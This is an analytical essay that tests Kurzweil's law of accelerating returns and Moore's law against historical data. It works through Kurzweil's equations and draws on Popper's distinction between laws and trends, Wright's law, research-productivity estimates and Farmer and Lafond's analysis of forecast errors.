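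Kurzweil and Nordhaus differ more on the years before 1945. Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 multiplies computing per dollar by about 10,000. Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold gain in the whole century before the Second World War. Extending his figure to 1950 at the postwar rate multiplies it by about ten again, which still leaves a gap of at least a hundredfold. Different ways of counting costs may explain part of the gap. Nordhaus included the cost of running a machine as well as buying it, and a faster desk calculator still needed an operator.

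If Nordhaus is right, the upward bend in Kurzweil's plot is largely a single break. Computing improved slowly until the war and quickly afterwards, and a smooth curve drawn through both periods has to bend. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested six long records of progress in storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a plain exponential for all six. This supports Kurzweil's claim that growth was faster than exponential over the long run. It doesn't establish a double exponential, because the test would also reject a plain exponential if growth had followed one exponential before a break and a faster one after it.

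Theodore Modis, a physicist who fits S-curves to social and technical trends, has been Kurzweil's most persistent critic. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he pointed out that Kurzweil gets double exponentials only when he divides performance by price. If performance rises along one S-curve and price falls along another, the ratio can grow faster for a while without any underlying acceleration. For example, if performance grows by 40% a year at a steady price, and the price then starts falling by 30% a year as well, growth in performance per dollar jumps from 40% to 100% a year. If performance then levels off while the price keeps falling, that growth drops to 43%.

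A chart that covers a century also makes a decade of slower growth hard to see. The blog post *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009, later updated with data to 2016) describes Kurzweil's curve as a double exponential that has held for over a hundred years. His formula predicts about a 720-fold gain between 2006 and 2016, while GPUs improving at the measured rate would have gained about 27-fold. The shortfall is also a factor of about 27, or 1.4 powers of ten. It would look like a small dip at the right-hand edge of a curve that has climbed nearly 19 powers of ten since 1900.

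### The equations

The essay also contains a model of why the growth rate should rise. Let V be computing speed per unit of cost, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to speed:

V = C₁W and W = C₂∫V dt.

Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W. The solution, as Kurzweil says, is an ordinary exponential, W = W₀e^(kt), where k = C₁C₂ and W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Taken literally, his integral starts from zero knowledge, which would keep W at zero for ever, so W₀ has to be added.

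He then lets spending on computing, N, grow exponentially at a rate g, so that N = N₀e^(gt), and makes new knowledge proportional to spending multiplied by speed. The equation becomes

dW/dt = kNW = kN₀e^(gt)W.

Kurzweil leaves out the steps between this equation and his answer. They are short, and neither he nor the critics discussed here set them out:

1. Dividing both sides by W gives d(ln W)/dt = kN₀e^(gt).
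2. Integrating gives ln W = ln W₀ + (kN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1).
3. Taking the exponential of both sides gives W = W₀ exp[(kN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

The logarithm of W grows exponentially, so W is a double exponential. But the answer in the 2001 essay is

V = Cₐ × (C_b^(C_c t))^(C_d t).

Multiplying the exponents simplifies Kurzweil's printed answer to Cₐ × C_b^(C_c C_d t²). The exponent contains t squared, so the growth rate rises by the same amount each year. In a double exponential it would rise by the same percentage. If the growth rate is 10% now and 20% in ten years, the printed answer makes it 30% after twenty years and 40% after thirty, whereas a double exponential makes it 40% and 80%. The printed answer does not solve the equation Kurzweil started from, and he was wrong to call it a double exponential.

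The mistake matters little, because Kurzweil's conclusion does follow from his assumptions. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, gives the correct solution. The mistake also doesn't affect the formula fitted to the 49 machines, because he chose its constants to match the data and did not derive them from the model.

The fitted formula conflicts with the corrected model, though. By step 1, the growth rate of knowledge is kN, so it should double whenever spending doubles. On the fitted curve, the growth rate takes 57 years to double, so spending should have grown by just 1.2% a year. The appendix puts the resources available for computing at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At 1.2% annual growth, that implies about $480 billion a year in 1945, when hardly any electronic computers existed. Actual spending must have grown many times faster, with much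 less effect on the growth rate than the model predicts.

### What the model assumes

The likely weak point is the assumption that knowledge grows in full proportion to computing power. Suppose it grows only in proportion to the square root, perhaps because the easy discoveries come first:

dW/dt = kN√W.

If spending keeps growing at the rate g, W eventually grows as e^(2gt), an ordinary exponential. If spending stops growing, W rises only as the square of time. Any power below one gives the same pattern, so the double exponential requires returns that do not diminish at all. A model with diminishing returns fits the postwar record better, because it allows spending to rise enormously while computing improves at a roughly constant rate. In such a model, that steady rate lasts only as long as spending keeps rising.

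Kurzweil's other assumption, that speed is proportional to knowledge, matters just as much. Two years before Kurzweil's essay, the roboticist Hans Moravec tried several versions of it in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He set the constants to one and varied only how speed depends on knowledge and where new knowledge comes from.

| Speed V for knowledge W | New knowledge comes from | Result |
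|---|---|---|
| V = e^W | people working at a steady pace | ordinary exponential |
| V = e^W | computers alone | infinite speed at a finite date |
| V = W | computers alone | ordinary exponential |
| V = W² | people and computers | infinite speed at a finite date |

Kurzweil calls V = C₁W conservative because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit and a better algorithm each double the speed, together they quadruple it. But if all inventions multiplied like this, V would equal e^W, and Kurzweil's feedback would produce infinite speed at a finite date. He considers equations of that kind in the 2005 appendix and rejects them, since infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing stock of knowledge takes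 more and more computing.

Small changes in the assumptions therefore turn steady growth into infinite growth, and the theory gives no way to tell which version is right. Kurzweil chose the double exponential because he thought it matched the data. The equations show that acceleration is possible under certain assumptions, but they add no evidence that it is happening.

A further problem is that spending cannot outgrow the economy for ever. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argued that inflation-adjusted US economic output fits an S-curve about three times better than an exponential, and that its growth rate would decline from 2013. In a reply published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said that economic output had nothing to do with his thesis because output is not an information technology. Yet in his 2005 appendix, the growing economy helps to supply the resources that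 produce the second level of exponential growth. If spending levels off, his own equation gives only an ordinary exponential.

By the time of that reply, Kurzweil was also stating the law more narrowly. In 2001 he applied it to "all of technology" and to any evolutionary process, but in 2012 he applied it to the price-performance and capacity of information technologies. The narrower version is easier to test, and it excludes most of the counterexamples Modis had collected, such as car accidents and AIDS cases.

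### Does a successor always arrive in time?

Modis's main objection is that every natural growth process follows an S-curve. Kurzweil replied that he had said the same of each paradigm, and that growth is exponential across the whole series of paradigms. Modis answered that a series of small S-curves can itself form a larger one, as happened with the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries and then ended. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, since computing had already passed through several paradigms. He also calculated from the physics of computation that it could still improve by a factor of trillions before reaching a limit.

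That calculation shows there is room for improvement, but it gives no reason to expect engineers to find the next technique by the time they need it. Four paradigm changes are not many to generalise from, and growth has also slowed badly within a paradigm, as it did around 1980.

Modis's own method is no more reliable. He tried to estimate how close a trend is to its ceiling from its "knee", the point where growth starts to look explosive. But he also explains that an exponential has no knee, and that where one appears depends on the scale of the graph. In 2012 he concluded from Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips that transistor counts would grow less than eightfold before growth stopped. His counts were for Intel's processors. At the rate Epoch AI measured, the number of transistors on machine-learning chips grew about 14-fold between 2012 and 2023.

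Kurzweil makes a more specific prediction about the sixth paradigm, which he expected to arrive during the 2010s. His 2001 essay names nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, as one possible material, along with three-dimensional silicon chips and several other technologies. An essay from about the same time describes the sixth paradigm as "massively parallel computing in three dimensions", running models inspired by biology.

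GPUs and AI accelerators match part of that description. They perform huge numbers of operations in parallel, and people use them mostly to run artificial neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain. But by Kurzweil's definitions, they are improvements within the fifth paradigm. Their makers still print transistors on flat silicon and try to shrink them, which is how he defines that paradigm. He also lists parallel processing among the improvements in computer design that had accompanied integrated circuits all along.

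Stacked chips are closer to what he predicted. In his 2012 reply he said the sixth paradigm was "now underway", because makers of memory and image sensors were already stacking circuits in three dimensions. Today's AI processors rely on stacked memory. But a new paradigm also has to restore growth in computing per dollar, and stacking alone does not do this. Engineers who halve the area of a transistor get twice as many from the same silicon, while putting one finished chip on top of another doubles the silicon along with the transistors. Stacking usefully shortens the distance data must travel, but it lowers the cost per transistor only if a single manufacturing step can form many layers at once.

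Kurzweil was right that computing would keep improving after clock speeds stalled, and about the importance of parallel hardware. But no new technology has yet replaced the flat integrated circuit the way that circuit replaced separate transistors. In the same reply, he said that improvement in price-performance was accelerating. Coyle and Hampton partly support him. They found that once new kinds of chip and cloud computing are counted, the long decline in the cost of computing did not slow until the mid-2010s. But their figures show no acceleration, and the slowdown came in the decade when Kurzweil expected the new paradigm.

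Kurzweil also argued that measures of hardware leave out progress in software. He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is a striking example of knowledge raising computing power, but the gain for other kinds of problems could be far smaller.

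### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil relies on a list of milestones from the origin of life to the internet to show acceleration beyond computing. The gaps between them shrink from billions of years to a few decades. In the 2001 essay he says that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He seems to have applied each decade's final rate to the whole decade, since ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the starting rate add up to 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years, though neither total means much without a way to measure a year of progress.

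The data behind the chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book came from Modis, who had collected them for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002). Modis gathered lists of turning points, 302 events in all, from scientists and reference works and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the internet. He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important and that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. On those assumptions, a shorter gap means a larger change.

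Modis has acknowledged that the data are weak. Kurzweil presented the chart as the work of 15 independent sources, but Modis says only 12 were. Of the other three, one had dates that Modis added himself, one consisted of his own guesses, and one was an average of 13 of the other 14 lists. One list came from a biology professor's homework assignment, and only one covered the whole period with its own dates. The rest came from specialists, who included more events from their own fields.

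Even a good list of milestones would be biased towards recent events, because people remember more of them. Modis concedes that this bias alone could explain the pattern. If someone lists milestones from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, the gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years, so change seems to accelerate towards the present. Someone in 1500 whose milestones were spaced the same way would have seen the same acceleration, peaking in 1500. Someone once told Modis that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years.

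In his 2012 reply to Modis, Kurzweil defends the computing trend at length but does not address these problems. He had earlier objected to Modis's use of the same data, arguing that shorter gaps between milestones do not always mean greater complexity, since mass extinctions reduce it. Modis answered that by the next milestone, life had become more complex than before the extinction.

Modis used the milestones to make forecasts, fitting both an exponential and an S-curve to them. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. The S-curve predicted the next in 2033 and another in 2078. Twenty years after his first article, Modis said that none of the milestones predicted by the exponential had appeared. That is evidence against runaway acceleration, although Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone.

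In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts artificial intelligence as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than his own S-curve had forecast. The last three gaps between milestones on his new list are 46, 46 and 28 years, so the most recent is the shortest. He still fits a curve that peaks about now and puts the next milestone around 2050. His evidence for the fit includes an R² of 0.98, the statistic he had criticised Kurzweil for relying on, though he also checks for bias. Because his method can move a milestone by a decade and still reach the same conclusion, it is a poor test of either man's theory.

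### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Counting Kurzweil's successful predictions is harder than it seems, because many of them are difficult to mark right or wrong. In 2001 he wrote that during the 2010s computers would read on their own and understand what they read. By the end of that decade language models could process almost any text, but whether they understood it depends on what "understand" means. Around the same time, he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. That forecast is easier to judge, and it has not come true.

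*Halfway to the Singularity*, a blog review of the forecasts in Kurzweil's 2005 book, finds him good at predicting the direction of technology but less accurate the further ahead he looks. This fits the computing record, where he was right about parallel machines and wrong about the pace. The review also describes him as reluctant to admit mistakes. A general success rate would be weak evidence for or against the law of accelerating returns, because someone can predict that portable computers will become common without assuming that the growth rate keeps rising.

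His most famous prediction, that an AI will be able to pass as human by 2029, has a clearer test. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes his $20,000 bet on it with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil expected researchers to build such an AI by working out how the human brain operates. He could win the bet and still be wrong about the method, since engineers might succeed without understanding the brain.

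Kurzweil's predicted dates have hardly changed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can, and 2045 for the "Singularity", when he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Sarosiek's review of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, titled *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (2025), objects mainly that he neglects the ethical and social problems of such a future. The slowdown in ordinary processors challenges the dates more directly, because he derived them from a curve on which computing per dollar would by now be doubling in less than a year.

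## Are these laws, or summaries of what has happened so far?

Both claims describe trends rather than physical laws. Moore's law held while smaller transistors were also cheaper, sales kept growing and companies could keep adding researchers. Kurzweil gives a reason for growth to continue, but he names no condition for it that could fail this century. A forecaster who relies on either claim has to specify the conditions under which the trend would continue.

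### Popper on laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished laws from trends in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories that claim to have found the direction of history. In his sense, a law applies wherever its conditions hold, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of the past. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints his example of a thread that breaks under any weight above one pound. Someone who knows this rule, and knows that a two-pound weight is about to hang from the thread, can predict that it will break. Knowing only that the thread has held every day for a year is not enough to predict this, because that record does not include the weight.

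Popper accepted that trends exist and that people can explain them. He objected to "absolute trends", which people expect to continue whatever happens. Marx, for example, saw a trend towards the accumulation of factories and machines, and Popper replied that it would hardly continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He advised people to keep imagining conditions under which a trend would disappear.

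The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* lists technical progress among the trends that Popper thought people had mistaken for laws. He also distinguished ordinary scientific predictions, which are conditional ("if X happens, Y will follow"), from prophecies, which are unconditional ("Y will happen"). Scientists can make long-term prophecies only about systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse because the solar system is close enough to that description. A forecast that chips will hold twice as many components in two years is also unconditional, but it lacks the same support because the chip industry is nothing like such a system.

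Popper went further and argued that no society can predict its own future knowledge, which would rule out most technology forecasts. That seems too strong. His argument rules out knowing a discovery before anyone has made it, but not estimating how fast some measure of performance will improve. Moore forecast the number of components on a chip ten years ahead, and came close, without knowing the designs that would achieve it.

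Popper's critics also deny that he proved laws of social development impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hudelson, who made this objection in defence of Marx in 1980. Kurzweil could make the same objection, but the history of life and technology has happened only once, so nobody can test a law of its development on a second case.

### What a law would have to provide

A law should let us work out what would have happened in other circumstances. The rule about the thread implies that it would have held half a pound. We can't use Moore's law to work out how many components a chip would have today if companies had spent half as much on research. Kurzweil's theory implies that some other technique would have taken over if the integrated circuit had failed, but not how soon, and a delay of ten years would ruin a forecast.

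Some evidence suggests that the trend did not depend on Moore himself. In *Moore's Law at Forty*, Moore (2006) recalled that he was not alone in making projections in 1964, when executives from the leading chip companies met at a conference in New York. Other people would probably have noticed the same growth without him. But we can infer little from this about whether the growth would have continued with less money or a material harder to work with than silicon.

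A law should also state its conditions. Moore did this better than many people who later quoted him, since he limited his first forecast to about ten years and in 1975 named the cause of the coming slowdown. But he left out other conditions. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) points out that his original argument treated the cost of designing chips and building factories as negligible and assumed that buyers would take everything the industry made. The assumption about factories was badly wrong, as a new one cost about $2 billion by 2002, and one for TSMC's latest processes costs more than ten times as much.

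Kurzweil says growth depends on two resources, the tools that each stage of technology provides for the next and the variety that human ingenuity and changing markets supply. He considers both practically unlimited, and he does not expect the physical limits of matter and energy to constrain growth for a century or more. A forecaster therefore has nothing to check in the meantime, which makes Kurzweil's trend "absolute" in Popper's sense.

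The last requirement for a law is a mechanism. Kurzweil proposes that better computers help people design still better ones, but this feedback produces double exponential growth only if returns to knowledge don't diminish. Moore explained why, in any given year, a certain number of components per circuit gave the lowest cost per component, but not why that number should double at a regular rate.

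### Smaller transistors

Geometry explains part of Moore's law, since more transistors fit on the same silicon if each one is smaller. Until the mid-2000s, Dennard scaling made smaller transistors faster too. Both benefits gave companies good reason to shrink transistors again as soon as they could.

Before 1975, though, growth came from finer lines, larger chips and clever design, and Moore gave clever design the most credit. Tuomi noticed that Moore's calculation used 64,000 components for the newest chip, which stored 16,384 bits, while his graph showed about 32,000. Using 32,000 halves the contribution of clever design, but it is still larger than that of either finer lines or larger chips.

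According to Mollick, once engineers ran out of clever design improvements, the progress of memory chips came entirely from finer lines and larger chips, both of which improved at a fairly steady pace. Geometry doesn't explain that pace, since it would be the same if the industry shrank its transistors every five years instead of every two. Engineers couldn't work out the pace from physics either. Many expected the usual method of printing circuits with light to fail by the mid-1980s, and some companies developed expensive replacements for it, but the old method lasted decades longer.

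### A target for the industry

A popular explanation for the timing is that companies made the forecast come true. The Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50* describes Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy that guided executives worldwide. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed more generally that technical trends persist partly because engineers and investors expect them to and plan accordingly. He complained that scholars studied the effects of Moore's law but left its causes to others. Robert Schaller examined those causes in a 1997 history of the law, and Mollick did so later.

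A target can help because many companies have to be ready at the same time. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials, design software and factories, all of which take years to develop. Suppliers have no customers if they are ready too early and hold everyone up if they are late. In the 1990s the industry began to publish its timetable in roadmaps. By 2001 the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, written by experts, extended to 2016. The roadmap assumed that Moore's law would continue, perhaps more slowly, although it projected that most known techniques would reach or approach their limits within 10 to 15 years.

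Companies planning around Moore's law cannot explain the early growth. Moore said of his 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." The first widely read articles about the law appeared in 1977, when the number of components had already doubled about sixteen times. The explanation fits the following two decades better, when the pace of memory chips settled at a doubling about every 26 months. Even then, Mollick thinks foreign competition did much to maintain that pace. One maker's memory chips could replace another's, so customers chose mainly on price, and a new generation with four times the capacity came out every two or three years. A company in that market had to keep up whether or not it believed in Moore's law.

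A target also can't change what is physically possible. Clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, while the roadmap was still in use. The last edition came out in 2016, and by then only a few companies still made the most advanced chips. Density has grown slowly since, but this is only weak evidence that the roadmap had made it grow faster, since companies may equally have dropped the shared timetable because they could no longer keep to it.

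The evidence fits a limited role for the roadmap, which probably made progress steadier and helped suppliers coordinate, while other causes determined how fast progress could be. Tuomi denies that Moore's law drove the industry at all, since chips did not develop as Moore had predicted, but a target can speed up work even when companies miss it.

### Buyers and investors

Revenue from each generation of chips had to fund the next, so sales had to grow. Tuomi argues that the industry repeatedly came close to running out of customers and found new ones just in time. New demand came first from digital watches and calculators, then from larger computers, the IBM personal computer in the 1980s, and the internet in the 1990s. New software also kept requiring more powerful machines.

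The microprocessor also helped by reducing the number of designs chip makers needed. Moore recalled that around 1965 they faced demand for hundreds of new designs a week, in batches of 10 to 100. A general-purpose processor let them make one design in huge numbers and leave customers to adapt it with software. In Tuomi's account, this moved the industry's design problem to programmers.

Prices give some support to the view that the pace depended on the market. Tuomi cites estimates by Berndt and colleagues that the price of desktop computers, adjusted for quality, fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year in the boom of 1994 to 1999. At those rates, the price halved in about 42, 20 and 16 months respectively. Tuomi concludes that it took 24 months to halve even in the boom, and so never kept up with the popular 18-month version of the law, but he mistakenly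 treats a 41% fall as 41% growth.

His broader point still holds after the correction, because these rates are far from constant. The estimates are also uncertain. Another study he cites, by Pakes, puts the price decline from 1995 to 2000 at only 17% a year, a halving every 45 months. Fast price cuts during a boom also do not show that demand caused them, since cheaper and better computers attract more buyers. Tuomi mentions the economist Robert Gordon's argument that manufacturers had to keep improving their machines because customers would otherwise have stopped buying new ones.

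### Learning from production

Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, the cost of making one unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared it with a simple exponential fall in cost over time, which they call Moore's law. The two are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially.

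Let C be the cost of a unit and Z the total number made so far.

1. Wright's law is C = aZ^(−b), so ln C = ln a − b ln Z.
2. If total production grows exponentially at a rate r, then Z = Z₀e^(rt), so ln Z = ln Z₀ + rt.
3. Substituting gives ln C = (ln a − b ln Z₀) − brt.

The term in brackets is constant, so cost falls exponentially at the rate br. A plot of cost against time is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as Moore's law predicts, even if production causes the decline.

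| | b (Wright's law) | r (growth of total production) | b × r | Measured fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.849 | 0.582 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| DRAM memory | 0.680 | 0.634 | 0.431 | 0.446 |

The rates in the table use natural logarithms. For transistors, they correspond to a fall in cost of about 39% a year, or 44% with each doubling of total production, which took 1.2 years. The close match between the last two columns is not evidence that production lowers cost, because any two quantities that both change exponentially will produce nearly the same match, whatever the reason.

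Wright's law and a simple exponential trend would give different predictions if factories started making the same number of transistors each year instead of more. At the growth rate in the table, the total made so far equals about 1.7 years of current output, so ten more years would multiply it by 6.8. Wright's law predicts that the cost would fall about fivefold over those ten years, while the exponential trend predicts a 145-fold fall.

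Moore's law relates a technology's improvement to time, while Wright's law relates it to cumulative production. Historical data rarely allow a test between them, because cumulative production changes much more smoothly than annual production. Lafond and colleagues tested both methods on 51 products and found that the two methods' errors were nearly always similar. They also mention two objections to Wright's law. Lower prices can cause higher production, and other researchers have found technologies that improved greatly before anyone had made many units.

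Wright's law comes closer than Moore's law to what Popper wanted from a law. It predicts how much cost will fall if cumulative production rises, and it applies to many products, so researchers can test it more than once. If production really does lower cost, Wright's law would also be more useful than Moore's law to someone deciding whether to build more factories.

### More researchers for each doubling

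Moore's law also needed a growing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures this effort by dividing the semiconductor research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The paper assumes that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, so each researcher contributed one eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, measured this way, fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) keeps the 18-fold figure.

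The estimate of an 18-fold decline depends on which research is counted. Other ways of weighting the companies give declines of 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting only Intel gives 347-fold, but Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4% of the industry's research, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. The decline is smaller if doubling the number of researchers produces less than double the ideas because they duplicate one another's work. It is larger than 18-fold if the doubling described by Moore's law slowed before 2014.

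Bloom and colleagues describe the pattern with an equation. If A is the number of transistors on a chip and S the research effort, then

(dA/dt)/A = αA^(−β)S.

The left side is the growth rate. The constant α sets the scale, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. For the growth rate to stay steady, S must grow at β times that rate. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35% a year (compounded continuously, which doubles them in two years), so β is 7/35, or 0.2.

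The equation also shows what would happen if research effort stopped growing. Treating S as constant and integrating gives

A = A₀(1 + βgt)^(1/β),

where g is the growth rate when effort levels off. With β = 0.2 and g = 0.35, this becomes A₀(1 + 0.07t)⁵. Growth continues, but it is no longer exponential.

| Years after effort levels off | Doubling time | Total growth | Total growth if the old rate had continued |
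|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 years | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.4 years | 14-fold | 33-fold |
| 20 | 4.8 years | 80-fold | 1,100-fold |
| 30 | 6.1 years | 290-fold | 36,000-fold |

The difference is modest after ten years and very large after thirty. Transistor counts on machine-learning chips have doubled only every 2.9 years since 2010. If research effort was still rising over that period, progress has become harder more quickly than a β of 0.2 implies. The equation also leaves out physical limits, so it may overestimate progress once transistors are a few atoms wide.

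Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions the assumption that growth should be exponential. Going from 32 million times the original density to 64 million is a far bigger step than going from one to two, so it is not surprising that it takes many more people. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. The objection is fair to chip researchers, who add far more transistors per person than their predecessors did, but it doesn't help forecasters, because their predictions depend on the doubling continuing.

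Bloom and colleagues also point out that chips are the easiest case they studied. They estimate β at more than 3 for the whole US economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so fast, which it did because better chips were so valuable. Many companies treated the doubling as a target and hired whoever they needed to meet it. Freethink's *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* adds that there will be things to invent as long as people have unsolved problems, but accepts that improvements might get harder.

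Artificial intelligence might supply the extra effort. Kurzweil imagined a thousand machine scientists, each far more intelligent than a person and a thousand times as fast, doing a millennium of work in a year. In the equation, with β at 0.2, a tenfold increase in the number of transistors has to bring only about 1.6 times as much research effort to keep the growth rate steady. If AI made effort grow faster than that, progress would speed up.

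This assumes that AI can do the whole job. Chip research also involves building equipment, processing wafers and waiting for test results. If these take half the time needed to develop a new process, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the speed of development. AI could still extend the trend, but the trend would depend on the supply of AI researchers and on how quickly laboratories could test their ideas.

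### Survival and selection

The best argument for calling either trend a law is that it has persisted through so much change. Computing kept improving through several changes of technology, and defenders also cite its progress through the wars and depressions of the twentieth century. Kurzweil finds it remarkable that countless separate struggles between inventors and companies produce such smooth curves. Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated* compares the belief that progress will soon hit a wall to a conspiracy theory, because believers keep predicting the wall and it never appears.

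The Great Depression and the Second World War are weaker evidence that growth continues through disruption than they seem. Nordhaus found little growth before about 1944, so there was little for the Depression or most of the war to interrupt. Kurzweil's plot shows more growth in those years, but the early data are weak. The postwar evidence is much stronger, because growth continued through several recessions and at least two changes of technology.

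A trend can be smooth because it averages the work of thousands of independent teams, so one team's failure hardly affects the total. But chip companies also depended on some of the same things, such as growing sales and the physics of small transistors. When leakage current stopped voltages from falling, clock speeds stalled across the industry. A trend that has survived many small setbacks may therefore still not survive the loss of something all its contributors need.

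Leaving out data has also made the record look better. Moore's 1975 graph included no chips from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that it was hard to find any from those years that came close to the limit of what was possible. That was reasonable for a graph of the best manufacturers could achieve. But Robert Noyce, his Intel co-founder, reprinted the graph in Science in 1977 with a label that suggested it covered circuits in general. According to Mollick, the missing chips would have fallen below the line.

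People also choose which trends to study. Lafond and colleagues took most of their 51 products from earlier papers on experience curves and kept only technologies that had improved significantly. They acknowledge that the sample is not representative. It can show how well two methods forecast technologies that improve, but not how often technologies improve.

Suppose 100 trends each have a 70% chance of lasting through each decade. After fifty years about 17 will have lasted, and people are likely to call those laws. Each will have a perfect record, but its chance of lasting another decade will still be 70%. A long record can be good evidence that a trend is unusually robust, but only if someone also counts the trends that failed.

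The rise in clock speed and the fall in the cost of a transistor were once among the most reliable trends in computing. Outside computing, Bloom and colleagues report that US life expectancy rose by about 3.8 years a decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by 1.8 years a decade after 1950. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Their growth did not generally accelerate, although research on improving corn and soybean seed grew 23-fold in forty years. These cases count against Kurzweil's original claim about all technology, but count less strongly against his later, narrower one.

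A trend that has stopped can also start again. The New Atlantis' *Must Growth Doom the Planet?*, a review of the scientist Vaclav Smil's work on growth, cites oil production, where horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing started a new S-curve near the top of an old one. Kurzweil expects the same pattern in computing. Smil himself thinks all growth ends sooner or later, and the review adds that people living through a trend are usually too close to it to tell which part of the curve they are on.

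## How far ahead can a technology trend be extended?

For fast-improving hardware, extending a trend gives a useful forecast for ten years or perhaps twenty. Thirty years out, the cost of a transistor could easily be a hundred times higher or lower than forecast, even if nothing interrupts the trend. That estimate is purely statistical, so it can't be used to predict when progress will reach a physical limit.

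### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors of a trend forecast should be and checked the result against real technologies. They used a general version of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by roughly the same percentage every year.

The usual way to fit such a trend is to draw a straight line through the logarithm of cost. If y(t) is the natural logarithm of cost in year t, then

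y(t) = y₀ + μt + e(t),

where μ is the yearly change, negative when costs fall, and e(t) is that year's distance from the line. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here each year's cost is the previous year's cost plus the average yearly change μ and a random shock n(t), whose typical size (standard deviation) is K.

If a factory fire doubles the price of memory this year, a forecaster using the straight line expects next year's price to be back near the line. A forecaster using the random walk starts from the doubled price, and the effect of the fire lasts until another shock cancels it. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

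Because shocks accumulate, the error grows with the horizon τ, the number of years ahead. If the record contains m yearly changes, the error grows as follows.

1. The forecast takes the latest cost and continues at the average past rate. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the record, since everything between them cancels out.
2. Over the next τ years, τ new shocks arrive. Each adds K² to the variance (the square of the typical error), so together they add τK².
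3. The average past rate is itself uncertain, with a variance of K²/m. Applying a slightly wrong rate for τ years adds τ²K²/m.
4. The total variance is therefore K²(τ + τ²/m).

The two parts of the error are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, most of the error comes from not knowing the true rate of progress, and only a longer record would reduce it. A short record also gives a poor estimate of K. Allowing for this multiplies the expected squared error by (m−1)/(m−3), where m is the number of yearly changes in the record. This factor is 2 for five changes and 1.06 for 37.

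### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to chemicals, beer and milk. They picked a past date, estimated the trend from the six years of data up to that date, and forecast every later year up to twenty years ahead. They repeated this from every possible starting date, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's own K so that they could pool the errors for steady and erratic technologies.

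The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to shocks that tend to continue in the same direction from one year to the next. They let each year's shock include a fraction θ of the previous year's. A value of θ = 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all horizons, partly because they chose it to fit those errors. Estimating θ from each technology's own history gave an average of only 0.25, though the histories were too short for a reliable estimate.

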